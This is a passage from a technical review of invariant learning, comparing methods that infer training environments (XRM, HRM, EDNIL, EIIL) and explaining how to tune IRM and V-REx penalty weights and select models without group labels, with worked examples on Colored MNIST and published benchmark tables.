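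BAM, another method that doesn't use group labels, did about as well as XRM on the four most widely used datasets, averaging 79.8% against XRM's 79.4%. XRM shows that one can do without group labels, but it is not clearly the best way to do so.

A second set of tests used CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across environments. On four of five collections of images from different sources, its average accuracy with XRM's environments was either higher than with the human ones or at most 1.2 points lower. On the fifth, DomainNet, it was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the human ones. None of these experiments used IRM, V-REx or IB-IRM, so there is no direct evidence on how XRM's environments would work with their penalties.

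XRM relies on the feature that a network learns more easily, whereas EIIL relies on the stronger one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, which varied whether shape or colour was invariant and which of the two was the more reliable cue in training. Colour is easier to learn than shape. In every version, the spurious feature agreed with the label on only 10% of the test images.

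| Invariant feature | Agreement of shape in training | Agreement of colour in training | ERM, test accuracy (%) | XRM with group DRO, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67 | 82 |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75 | 40 |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85 | 57 |

XRM succeeds in the second row even though shape is the stronger cue there, the kind of situation in which EIIL has difficulty. It fails in both rows where colour is invariant. These failures are expected from the impossibility theorem, because the first and last rows have identical pooled data, as do the two middle rows. The user therefore has to decide whether to discard the feature that is easiest to learn.

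Wrong labels are also likely to cause problems. Pezeshki and colleagues mention a method called CrossSplit that treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as a sign of a wrong label, whereas XRM treats them as a sign of an atypical example. In a dataset with many labelling errors, XRM's smaller environment would contain both mislabelled and atypical examples.

### Fitting a separate model to each environment

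Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), proposed by Jiashuo Liu and co-workers, infers environments without a reference model. According to *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, HRM treats the data as a mixture in which each hidden environment has its own function linking the spurious features to the label. It estimates these functions by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning examples to the functions that fit them best and refitting each function to its examples. HRM alternates this clustering with training an invariant predictor, and each step helps to improve the other.

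HRM assumes that spurious features differ more between the clusters than invariant features do, whereas EIIL relies on a biased reference model. HRM works on raw features, so it suits tables better than images. Its mean squared error on the house price data was 0.46, slightly lower than ERM's, but its accuracy was at chance (50%) in all six of Lin and colleagues' synthetic classification settings.

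The kernel version, KerHRM, extends the method to neural networks using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that turns training a network into a linear regression. It needs more computation as the data and the network grow, and its results vary between runs. On a version of Colored MNIST with 5,000 training images, its test accuracy with colour reversed averaged 58.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The best five runs averaged 66.1%.

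*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* introduces EDNIL, which clusters examples in a similar way with one network. The network has a shared body and several output layers, or heads, one for each environment. Every head predicts the label, and each example goes to the environment whose head predicts its label best. On Colored MNIST, one head could learn that red means label 1 and another that red means label 0. Exactly one of these two heads then predicts each image's label correctly, so the images are split by whether their colour agrees with their label.

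Other splits fit equally well. One head could always answer 1 and the other always 0, which would split the data by class, or the heads could learn opposite rules for shape. EDNIL adds three terms to its loss to steer the choice:

- The diversification term sharpens the differences between heads, so that each example clearly belongs to one of them.
- The label-independence term penalises environments that reveal the label, which excludes the split by class.
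- The invariance-preserving term penalises partitions in which the current invariant model has unequal risks. It is the variance penalty of V-REx with the roles exchanged: the model stays fixed and the environments change.

An IRM model trains on the current partition, and training alternates between the two networks. If the IRM model has begun to rely on shape, the last term discourages a partition that makes shape look unstable, so EDNIL can correct a poor first partition, which EIIL cannot do. But EDNIL uses only inputs and labels, so it cannot distinguish Colored MNIST from MCOLOR, where colour is the invariant feature, and must fail on one of them.

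The comparison with EIIL is useful because the researchers chose every method's settings using held-out data that resembled the training data, as a user without group labels would have to. The table gives accuracy in the hardest test condition. For IRM, the researchers used the known spurious feature to create the environments.

| Dataset | ERM (%) | EIIL (%) | EDNIL (%) | IRM, known spurious feature (%) |
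|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded, milder version | 40.7 ± 0.5 | 70.2 ± 1.7 | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 0.4 |
| Colored MNIST, label noise of 0.2 | 21.7 ± 0.8 | 63.1 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 0.4 | 75.2 ± 0.3 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 68.6 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 4.3 | 83.2 ± 2.2 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 52.6 ± 0.9 | 51.7 ± 1.3 | 54.5 ± 1.0 | 56.9 ± 1.1 |

On the two simple datasets, EDNIL comes close to IRM with ideal environments. On Waterbirds and SNLI its gain over ERM is smaller, and EIIL does worse than ERM. The Waterbirds experiment also supports Pezeshki and colleagues' complaint. When the reference model was trained for 500 steps instead of 100, EIIL had higher validation accuracy (95.8% against 94.7%) but clearly worse test results, so choosing by validation accuracy would have selected the worse model. EDNIL's results changed much less with the length of the initial training.

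Removing the label-independence term lowered accuracy on Adult-Confounded from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the level of ERM, because the environments then corresponded to the labels. Removing the invariance-preserving term lowered it to 72.5%. The number of heads mattered less. With five heads on Colored MNIST, the extra ones were mostly unused.

*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (2025) starts from a trained ERM model, as EIIL does, but infers the environments from properties of the model's representation space, the internal features it computes for each example. It aims to avoid the strong requirements that an earlier annotation-free method, presumably EIIL, places on the reference model. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy was comparable to that of the earlier method and of methods that use environment labels. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. ERM's predictions also follow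 colour almost perfectly on this benchmark, so the results cannot show whether the new method works better than the earlier one when the reference model is less biased.

### Matching a method to the available information

| What the user has | Method | What must hold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, place or annotations for each example | ZIN | The side variable adds nothing about the label beyond the invariant features, and every spurious feature's reliability varies with it | Too few side variables leave a spurious feature unexposed |
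| Inputs that probably include something unrelated to the label | TIVA | The reliability of the spurious features varies with that part of the input | No such part exists, or a learned combination of cues only appears suitable |
| Reason to think the spurious feature predicts the label better | Repeated environment inference | The first ERM model already favours the spurious feature | Each round strengthens a bias towards the invariant feature |
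| Reason to think the spurious feature is easier to learn | XRM | Confident mistakes on held-out examples reveal the spurious feature | The easy feature is the invariant one, or many labels are wrong |
| Reason to think hidden groups differ mainly in their spurious features | HRM for small tables, EDNIL for neural networks | Invariant features differ less between the groups | Unstable clustering in KerHRM, or groups that separate by the invariant feature |

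## Choosing the penalty weights

The penalty weight determines how much the penalties' comparison of the environments in a partition counts during training. At a weight of zero, IRMv1 and V-REx reduce to ERM. A very large weight can produce a model that gives nearly the same output for every input, because both penalties are zero when the output is always zero. The useful range of weights depends on the partition, the loss function, the amount of data and the batch size.

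### From colour to shape as the weight rises

A small linear model shows the transition in Colored MNIST. The label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1, and the model predicts the label by adding shape and colour, each multiplied by a coefficient. The loss is half the squared error, and the objective is the mean of the two risks plus $\beta$ times their variance. The best coefficients are as follows.

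| $\beta$ with environments A and B | $\beta$ with a split by colour agreement | Shape coefficient | Colour coefficient | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 | changes here |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 75% |

In the split by colour agreement, each environment's risk is weighted by its size. Accuracy jumps at a single value of $\beta$ because the larger coefficient determines the prediction for every image on which the cues conflict. The colour coefficient declines smoothly as $\beta$ increases and never reaches zero. Squared error at test time therefore keeps falling after the jump, from 1.43 at the jump to 0.80 at $\beta = 1{,}000$, compared with 0.75 for a model that uses only shape.

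V-REx leaves this residue because a small coefficient on colour lowers the average loss in proportion to the coefficient, but raises the variance in proportion to its square. When the coefficient is small enough, the gain is larger than the penalty.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, generalise this reasoning with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. They expand each training objective around the point where the model ignores a cue, and classify penalties by the lowest power of the network's parameters that they affect. In their simplest model the cue passes through two multiplied parameters, and the strength with which the trained model uses it is

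$$|b| = \frac{\max\big(|c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2 s)},\ 0\big)}{m + \lambda_4 s}$$

Here $c$ is the cue's average correlation with the label, $\mu$ is the weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, and $s$ measures how much the cue changes between environments. The weight $\lambda_2$ multiplies a quadratic penalty and $\lambda_4$ a quartic one. Raising $\lambda_2$ far enough brings the numerator to zero, at a finite value of $\lambda_2$, and the model then drops the cue entirely. Raising $\lambda_4$ only enlarges the denominator, so the model uses the cue less but never drops it entirely. Reducing the cue from half its original strength to a tenth requires making $\lambda_4$ nine times as large.

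V-REx belongs to the quartic class. IRM's leading term is also quartic, but its next term has the opposite sign, so Wang and colleagues predict that reliance on a cue can rise and fall as $\lambda$ grows, with sharp drops at large values. They observed both patterns in experiments on small networks. This agrees with the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, in which IRMv1 relies more on colour as $\lambda$ rises. A search for $\lambda$ should therefore not assume that accuracy has a single peak.

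The data in these experiments, unlike photographs, had separate coordinates for stable and spurious features. The analysis is also exact only for the simplest model. It predicts the shape of the curve better than the values of $\lambda$ at which the transitions occur, and those values shifted when Wang and colleagues changed the network.

### Where the useful range ends

If shape is equally reliable in every environment and the dataset is infinite, no $\beta$ is too large for V-REx, because the shape classifier has the same risk in every environment and so incurs no penalty. Real datasets are finite, and shape's reliability varies between their environments, so $\beta$ can be too large.

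Suppose shape agrees with the label on 77.5% of images in A and 72.5% in B. The average risk of using shape is still 0.25, but the variance of its risks is 0.000625. V-REx selects shape when $\beta$ is between about 53 and 400. Below that range it selects colour, and above it random guessing, which has a risk of 0.5 in both environments. If the reliability of shape varied as much as that of colour, V-REx would not select shape at any $\beta$.

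Sampling noise also limits the range. The next table uses cross-entropy, with each model's confidence free to vary. It gives the $\beta$ at which the shape model overtakes the colour model, and the $\beta$ at which noise in the penalty has halved the shape model's logits, reducing its confidence from 75% to 63%.

| Images per environment | Shape overtakes colour | Shape model's outputs halved |
|---|---|---|
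| 25,000 | about 45 | about 28,000 |
| 250 | about 57 | about 280 |

With a hundredth of the data, the upper limit falls by a factor of a hundred and the lower limit rises slightly. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where penalties damaged stable features earlier with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192.

Lin and colleagues' guarantee for ZIN also holds only when $\lambda$ lies within an interval. If $\lambda$ is below the interval, the penalty on a spurious feature is smaller than the amount by which the feature reduces the loss. If $\lambda$ is above it, estimation error makes even the invariant features look unstable, and the resulting penalty outweighs their contribution to prediction.

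On Colored MNIST with a recorded environment variable, the lower end of the interval for $\lambda$ was about 24. The upper end depends on how much a separate classifier for each environment can gain by fitting noise. With 50,000 images, this noise would make a representation that keeps nothing score better than one that keeps shape once $\lambda$ passed about 13,000. With 1,000 images, the limit would be about 260. ZIN also searches for the partition that maximises the penalty, which finds more noise than a fixed partition contains and narrows the interval further.

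The bottleneck weight $\gamma$ has an upper limit that depends on $\lambda$. With $\gamma$ at zero, IB-IRM is IRMv1. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the outputs, but IRMv1 penalises a model whose confidence is too low for its accuracy. When $\lambda$ is large, a shape model on Colored MNIST avoids that penalty only if its outputs are zero or give 75% confidence. If the bottleneck applies to the final output, zero becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.11. Ahuja and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.58 when they calculated training speed, but for a noise-free problem without the IRMv1 penalty.

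### A new partition needs a new weight

On Colored MNIST, the V-REx threshold for $\beta$ was 40 with the hand-made environments. It was 0.4 when the data were split perfectly by colour agreement and the risks were weighted by environment size. Random environments gave no threshold.

A $\beta$ of 100 tuned on A and B is therefore 250 times the threshold for inferred environments. Using it there does no harm on perfectly clean data, but in the example with blurred images, random guessing had the lower penalised loss when $\beta$ was above about 41. Conversely, a model trained on A and B with a $\beta$ of 1 carried over from inferred environments still relies on colour.

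A rough starting weight is the rise in average risk one would accept, divided by the ERM model's penalty on the new partition. For V-REx this gives $0.10/0.0025 = 40$ for A and B and $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$ for the inferred environments. For IRMv1, moving from colour to shape raises the cross-entropy by about 0.14, and the colour model's mean penalty in A and B is 0.0075, so the starting weight is about 19. For the inferred environments, it is about 0.12.

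#### Batch size

Changing the batch size can matter as much as changing the partition. In an earlier comparison that measured risk by counting mistakes, using batches of 32 images per environment raised the V-REx threshold from 40 to about 66. The result is worse with cross-entropy because the colour model can reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence.

Colour is right on 85% of the images and shape on 75%, which is 35 and 25 points better than chance. A colour model with outputs $25/35$ as large as a shape model's therefore lowers the loss at least as much. Shrinking its outputs this much cuts its penalty roughly in half. Shape can therefore win at some $\beta$ only if colour's penalty is at least 1.96 times as large as shape's when their outputs are equally large.

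For outputs of size $a$ and $n$ images per environment in each batch, the expected penalties are

$$a^2\Big(0.0025 + \frac{0.0625}{n}\Big) \ \text{ for colour}, \qquad \frac{0.09375}{n}\,a^2 \ \text{ for shape}$$

Their ratio reaches 1.96 at about 49 images. With fewer images, no $\beta$ makes shape the better choice in expectation. Larger batches fix this, and if memory is short, one can accumulate each environment's risk over several batches before computing the variance.

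### Weights in published experiments

Published values of $\lambda$ for IRMv1 span six orders of magnitude. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, used the values in the first three rows of the table, and Grunenwald and colleagues used the rest.

| Task | Model | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, and the same task with pictures of clothing | ResNet-18 | 1,000,000 |
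| PACS and VLCS, image collections from several sources | ResNet-18 | 1 |
| Synthetic regression | linear, ten coefficients | 1 or 10 |
| Texts with inserted or induced cues | frozen DistilBERT, linear classifier | 100 |
| Biographies in which gender predicts profession | same | 1,000 |
| Film reviews with misleading actors' names | same | 10 to 100 |

Yoshida and Slavakis took both of their image values from earlier papers, so the values reflect convention more than a search. A weight of a million is about 50,000 times the starting value of 19 calculated above. Even so, it need not flatten the model's predictions, because a flexible network can cancel chance differences between two fixed environments by slightly changing its outputs. With fresh batches at every step, the network would have no fixed differences to cancel.

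#### Four weights on nine text tasks

Grunenwald and colleagues chose their weight of 100 by comparing 50, 75, 100 and 125 across three datasets, three types of cue and four levels of label noise. They judged each weight by accuracy on data with the cue reversed. They conclude that every weight beats ERM and that the exact choice matters little.

Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The best weight was 125, the largest tested, in 15 of the 36 combinations they report, and 50, the smallest, in nine. The best value was therefore at an edge of the grid in two thirds of cases, and a better one may lie outside it. The largest weight was only two and a half times the smallest, which is too narrow a range to establish that results are insensitive to $\lambda$.

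ERM also outperformed IRM at every penalty weight in all 12 combinations where a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the paper's main comparison, however, IRM outperformed ERM on this type of cue. The difference may arise because the search averaged over two strengths of the cue, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

The best weight tended to rise with label noise. One test used news articles with inserted words that copied the label. With clean labels, IRM reached 80.9% at a weight of 75 but only 67.7% at 125. ERM scored 80.7%, so a penalty offered almost no gain. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ERM fell to 30.9%, and IRM improved from 76.6% at a weight of 50 to about 80% at 100 and 125.

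On news articles selected by length, with 20% label noise, accuracy dropped from 79.7% at a penalty weight of 100 to 61.2% at 125. This looks like a failed run, because a weight of 125 gave 81.2% at 10% noise and 78.6% at 25%. But the search used only one random seed, so the weight may instead have been too large.

#### Overcorrection on film reviews

For the film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced some actors' names so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested how far accuracy fell when a review contained the actor usually paired with the opposite sentiment. The overall figure averages over reviews with no inserted name, with a matching name and with a misleading name.

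| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Fall on negative reviews (points) | Fall on positive reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 25$ | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 50$ | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 75$ | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The average of the two falls in accuracy is smallest at a weight of 100, but only because one of them is negative and partly cancels the other. At that weight, adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review makes the model more accurate, so the model has begun to treat the name as a sign of a positive review rather than a negative one. If the signs are ignored, the model depends least on the names at a weight of 75. Choosing the weight by overall accuracy would give 10, which removes only about a fifth of the dependence.

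The best weight for overall accuracy also rose with the frequency of the inserted names, from 10 when a tenth of the training reviews contained one to 25 or 50 when a quarter did. Suppressing a rare cue should take a larger weight because the cue produces a smaller penalty, but ERM also relies on it less, so there is less accuracy to recover.

Biographies needed an even larger weight, with $\lambda$ set to 1,000. When the link between gender and profession was reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 78.8% for IRM and 43.4% for ERM. The encoder and type of classifier were the same as for the film reviews, so knowing the architecture is not enough to determine the weight to within a factor of ten.

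### When a network fits every label

No penalty weight helps if the network has memorised the training set. Suppose it gives the correct label on all 50,000 images, including those with flipped labels, with logits of magnitude 10. The cross-entropy loss is then about 0.000045 on every image, so any group of images has the same average loss, and the V-REx variance penalty is zero whether the partition is hand-made, inferred or random.

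The IRMv1 gradient has a size of about 0.00045 in each environment, and its square is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. At a penalty weight of a million, this adds 0.2 to the loss, but the memorising network can reduce the weighted penalty to about 0.00002 by increasing its outputs to 15. A shape model has a loss of about 0.56. The memorising network can therefore reach a lower loss than the shape model at any $\lambda$, provided that its outputs can grow.

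Yoshida and Slavakis prove a general version. If the risks add up to at most $\delta$, then in every environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \le 2 L \delta$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the output scale $w$ changes. The proof is by contradiction. If the gradient were larger, adjusting $w$ would push the risk in that environment below zero, which is impossible for a loss that is never negative. Nothing in the argument depends on how the data are split or on which features the model uses. The bound can be loose, since $L$ grows with the size of the outputs, but for cross-entropy the loss falls much faster than $L$ rises.

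The bottleneck term discourages large outputs, but it does not lead the model to use shape, because a memorising network still has a lower loss than a shape network with outputs of the same size.

The experimental evidence for this kind of overfitting is suggestive. Yoshida and Slavakis trained a ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, on Colored MNIST for 500 epochs. During the last 50, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero, yet test accuracy was only 64.7%. A model that used only shape would also have a penalty near zero, so the low penalty does not by itself show memorisation. A network with about 0.3 million parameters reached 65.7%, but the one-point difference is within the variation between runs.

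Their remedy squares the gradient for each example before averaging, and adds either the variance of the result between environments or extra weight on the worst environment. The ResNet-18 reached 68.1% with the variance version. On PACS, the variance version scored 75.9%, above ordinary IRMv1 at 75.5% but below ERM at 76.7%.

The new penalty, which squares each example's gradient before averaging, needs its own weight. A shape model with 75% confidence has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in A and B, but a new penalty of about 0.23 in each. Part of the new penalty therefore comes from uncertainty that no model can avoid when labels are noisy.

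Yoshida and Slavakis also made the environments in a synthetic regression more alike, and IRMv1's error on the causal coefficients rose from 0.49 to 1.42. They tried only $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. The penalty on a spurious feature shrinks with the square of the difference between environments, so a larger $\lambda$ might have prevented some of the increase.

### When to switch the penalty on

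Annealing stops a large penalty from keeping a network's outputs near zero, where they often are at the start of training. For a shape model whose outputs have size $a$, the IRMv1 gradient is $a(s(a) - 0.75)$. It is zero at $a = 0$ and again at $a \approx 1.1$, where the model's confidence is 75%. Between these points, its square peaks at about 0.0041. With $\lambda = 100$, the penalty at that peak is 0.41, but the loss is only 0.10 lower than at $a = 0$. Gradient descent from a small starting value would therefore stay near zero, even though the shape solution has the lower penalised loss. Training first with little or no penalty moves the model past the peak.

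V-REx has no such barrier for shape, because a shape model has equal risk in every environment, whatever its output size. Delaying the penalty can still help in a real network, where partly learned features may be unstable for reasons unrelated to colour.

Raising the penalty weights too late lets the network memorise the training data, after which the penalties provide almost no training signal. On Colored MNIST, training accuracy above 85% is a sign of memorisation, since no rule based on shape and colour can do better. On other datasets, a widening gap between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out data from the same source suggests the same problem.

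The number of steps after the switch also matters, as it did for EIIL on Adult-Confounded. A short penalised phase leaves the model partway between its ERM solution and the penalised one, much as a smaller weight would, so the weight and the number of penalised steps should be tuned together.

#### Rescaling the loss

A sudden increase in the weight also multiplies the gradients. With plain gradient descent, a weight of 10,000 can make the first penalised step thousands of times too long. Dividing the whole loss by the weight whenever it exceeds 1 prevents this:

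$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \sum_e \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2$$

The minimum stays where it was, but the risk now has a weight of only $1/\lambda$, so learning from it becomes very slow once the penalty is small.

The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the loss by a constant factor has little effect. If that factor jumps suddenly, the estimate lags behind, and with the usual settings the first step after a large jump is about three times the normal length. Restarting the optimiser at the jump removes the outdated estimate.

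Rescaling can cause the opposite problem in Adam. Adam adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to its estimate of the gradient's size to avoid dividing by zero. If a parameter's gradient from the risk is 0.001 and $\lambda$ is a million, the rescaled gradient is $10^{-9}$, and Adam's steps shrink to about a tenth of their usual length. Rescaling also makes weight decay a million times weaker if the code adds it to the loss before dividing by $\lambda$. Weight decay applied separately by the optimiser keeps its strength.

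### When loss and penalty conflict

On Colored MNIST, any shift from using colour to using shape raises the training loss, so lowering the penalty conflicts with lowering the loss. A fixed penalty weight combines the two into a weighted sum, but minimising that sum cannot reach every reasonable trade-off between them.

Suppose a third classifier has an average risk of 0.22, which is lower than shape's, and a variance of 0.001, which is lower than colour's. It has a lower V-REx objective than shape only when $\beta$ is below 30, and a lower one than colour only when $\beta$ is above about 47. No $\beta$ meets both conditions, so even a finer grid would not select this classifier.

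Yoshida and Slavakis describe Pareto IRM, a method from 2022, as looking for Pareto-optimal trade-offs among the ERM loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. In these solutions, none of the three can be lowered without raising another. The method could find compromises like the third classifier. Someone must still choose among the trade-offs, and if the environments are random, the penalties contain only noise.

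Sometimes the conflict arises because no invariant predictor exists. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, they can label the same X-ray differently. A larger weight then removes useful information along with the spurious features. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, study this case. They fit a model with a random offset for each environment and average over possible offsets when predicting in a new one.

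They tuned IRM and V-REx by grid search, separately for each experiment. In a simulation where the environment affected the outcome directly, both methods had a higher risk than the random-offset model, and IRM's risk rose especially fast as the direct effect grew. Accuracy on four tasks of predicting molecular activity was as follows:

| Task | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | V-REx (%) | Random offsets (%) |
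|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 86.2 ± 7.0 | 80.6 ± 16.3 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 15.1 | 72.1 ± 15.8 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 65.3 ± 18.6 | 66.3 ± 23.1 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 69.3 ± 7.9 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

Results vary so much between runs that the differences between ERM, IRM and V-REx are weak evidence that any one method is better. Tuning the penalty weight did not make IRM or V-REx reliably better than ERM. If a search keeps selecting the smallest weight it tries, the most likely explanations are that the environments provide little information about the spurious feature or that the invariant relation does not hold.

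### A tuning procedure

The following procedure applies to one partition, one loss formula and one batch size. If any of them changes, the procedure has to start again. It assumes a legitimate validation measure, and finding one without group labels is a separate problem.

1. Train ERM and compute its unweighted penalty on the chosen environments and on several random partitions with the same group sizes. If the values are similar, improve the environments before tuning anything.
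2. Divide an acceptable rise in average risk by the ERM model's penalty to get a starting weight. Try zero and a logarithmic grid from about a tenth of the starting weight to a thousand times it, with each value roughly three times the last. If the best value lies at an edge, extend the grid.
3. Try at least three switching points: early in training, just before held-out accuracy stops improving, and somewhat later. Keep the number of penalised steps fixed while comparing them.
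4. For IB-IRM, tune $\gamma$ with $\lambda$ at zero first, then search a small grid over both. The best $\gamma$ for IB-ERM may be too large once the IRMv1 penalty is on.
5. Run the first pass with one seed, then repeat the best few settings and their neighbours with at least five. A full search over nine weights, three switching points and five seeds takes 135 runs, so a coarse first pass saves most of the cost.
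6. Log the risk in each environment, the penalty before weighting, the typical size of the outputs and the training accuracy. The weighted total alone can hide a failure, especially after rescaling.

| Average risk | Unweighted penalty | Other signs | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to ERM's | Close to ERM's | Accuracy like ERM's | Weight too small or penalty phase too short |
| Near zero | Near zero | Almost every training label fitted, large outputs | Memorised, so switch earlier or use a smaller network |
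| Near that of a constant prediction | Near zero | Outputs close to zero | Weight too large, or penalty on too early |
| Moderately above ERM's | Well below ERM's | Stable across seeds and neighbouring weights | Worth testing further |

With two balanced classes and cross-entropy, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a risk of about 0.69. Accuracy can look normal even when a model has collapsed to nearly this prediction, because tiny logits may still have the right sign. The size of the logits is therefore a more reliable indicator of collapse.

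## Selecting and checking a model without environment labels

Tuning a penalty weight requires a score for each trained model, usually its accuracy on held-out examples from the training data. On Colored MNIST, selecting the model with the highest score gives the wrong one. Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the held-out images and shape on 75%, as in training, so a classifier that uses colour scores higher than one that uses shape. A more thorough search therefore makes selecting the colour classifier more likely.

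The penalised loss also cannot be used to choose the penalty weight $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ never lowers any model's penalised loss, so a search that compared these losses across weights would always select $\beta = 0$.

If the user knew which validation images had a misleading colour, they could average the accuracy on those images with the accuracy on the rest. A model that relies on colour would score 50% and one that relies on shape would score 75%, so the user could select the shape model. But the user doesn't have this annotation, and Pezeshki and colleagues criticised methods that split data by training error for needing it too.

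### Finding usable validation data

Validation data collected under changed conditions need class labels but no environment labels. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses shape scores higher than one that uses colour on any set of images where colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, so the shift in the validation data can be much milder than in the test environment. If colour agreed with the label on 65% of the new images, the expected difference between the two models would be ten points, and about 170 images would make that difference twice its standard error. Smaller differences in accuracy would take more images to detect.

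If no such data exist, one can annotate a few hundred validation examples for the suspected spurious feature. This takes far less work than annotating the training set, but it requires knowing which feature to suspect.

Ghaznavi and colleagues avoided annotation by inferring environments on the validation data. One can then select the model with the highest accuracy in its worst inferred environment. If the environments are split by whether colour agrees with the label, this worst-case accuracy is zero for a model that uses colour and 75% for one that uses shape. The same rule would also choose the shape model on MCOLOR, where shape is spurious. If EIIL also produced the training environments, the validation score depends on the same assumption as training and cannot test it.

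### How researchers selected the published results

To avoid tuning on test data, Creager and colleagues kept the learning rate, weight decay and penalty strength of the original IRM experiment on Colored MNIST and tuned nothing further. But the choice of those settings had already depended partly on the test environment. This leak probably doesn't explain EIIL's good result, because the original settings suited the hand-made environments.

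Creager and colleagues evaluated each method on the Adult-Confounded test set with 20 randomly drawn settings and kept the best result. They call the results overly optimistic but think the ordering of the methods is still meaningful. If the 20 settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. Selecting on this test set also favours settings that are accurate on people who contradict the link between sex and income, even when those settings are less accurate on everyone else. This may have contributed to the signs of overcorrection in the penalised model.

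For Waterbirds, they reused settings for ERM and group DRO that earlier work had chosen on validation data with a larger share of atypical birds than the training data. They trained for a fixed 300 epochs so that the validation data would have no further influence.

On CivilComments, every method could use worst-group validation accuracy to select models. EIIL's grid had 32 combinations, with two options each for the final learning rate and the reference model's learning rate, optimiser, schedule and gradient clipping. This search chose the constant reference model, which turned the inferred environments into class labels. A good validation score therefore cannot show that the inferred partition is meaningful.

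### Results when every method gets the same search

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test-bed for comparing methods under equal conditions on datasets with known environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran every combination of dataset, algorithm and selection criterion from scratch. No method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any criterion. They don't claim that improvement is impossible, and an average can hide a gain on one dataset, since a seven-point gain on one of seven datasets raises the average by only one point.

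DomainBed has three selection criteria, as *SAND-mask* (2021) describes:

- Training-domain validation uses held-out data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST this favours colour, so it can make IRM look like ERM by selecting a tiny penalty weight.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training environment, each time keeping that environment for validation, and averages the scores.
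- Test-domain validation uses data from the test environment and serves as an oracle.

The one-point limit also held with oracle selection, so poor selection does not fully explain the missing gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation worked better than leaving one environment out.

Leaving one environment out is also a poor match for EIIL. With two environments, only one remains for training, so V-REx and IRMv1 can't be used to compare environments. With random groups, the procedure is ordinary cross-validation, which favours models that use the spurious feature.

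Later comparisons with known environments had similar results. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested several variants of IRM on seven datasets. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM, IRM and V-REx with its own method, EmBER, which performed best. Researchers who propose a rival method have little incentive to tune the older ones well, so the comparison of ERM with IRM and V-REx is more informative here than EmBER's lead.

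| Task | Source | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | V-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with artificial colours | Zhang and colleagues | 41.1 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR pictures with MNIST digits as the cue | Zhang and colleagues | 40.4 | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| A new variant of Colored MNIST | Slavutsky and colleagues | 65.0 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| VLCS | Zhang and colleagues | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| PACS | Zhang and colleagues | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
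| Telling quasars from stars | Slavutsky and colleagues | 89.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| Detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria | Slavutsky and colleagues | 58.7 | 58.8 | 57.1 |

The penalties help in the first three rows, where researchers created the spurious cue, but barely help in the last four. Sepsis prediction in intensive care was a partial exception. Slavutsky and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, and IRM scored 0.724, V-REx 0.697 and ERM 0.692.

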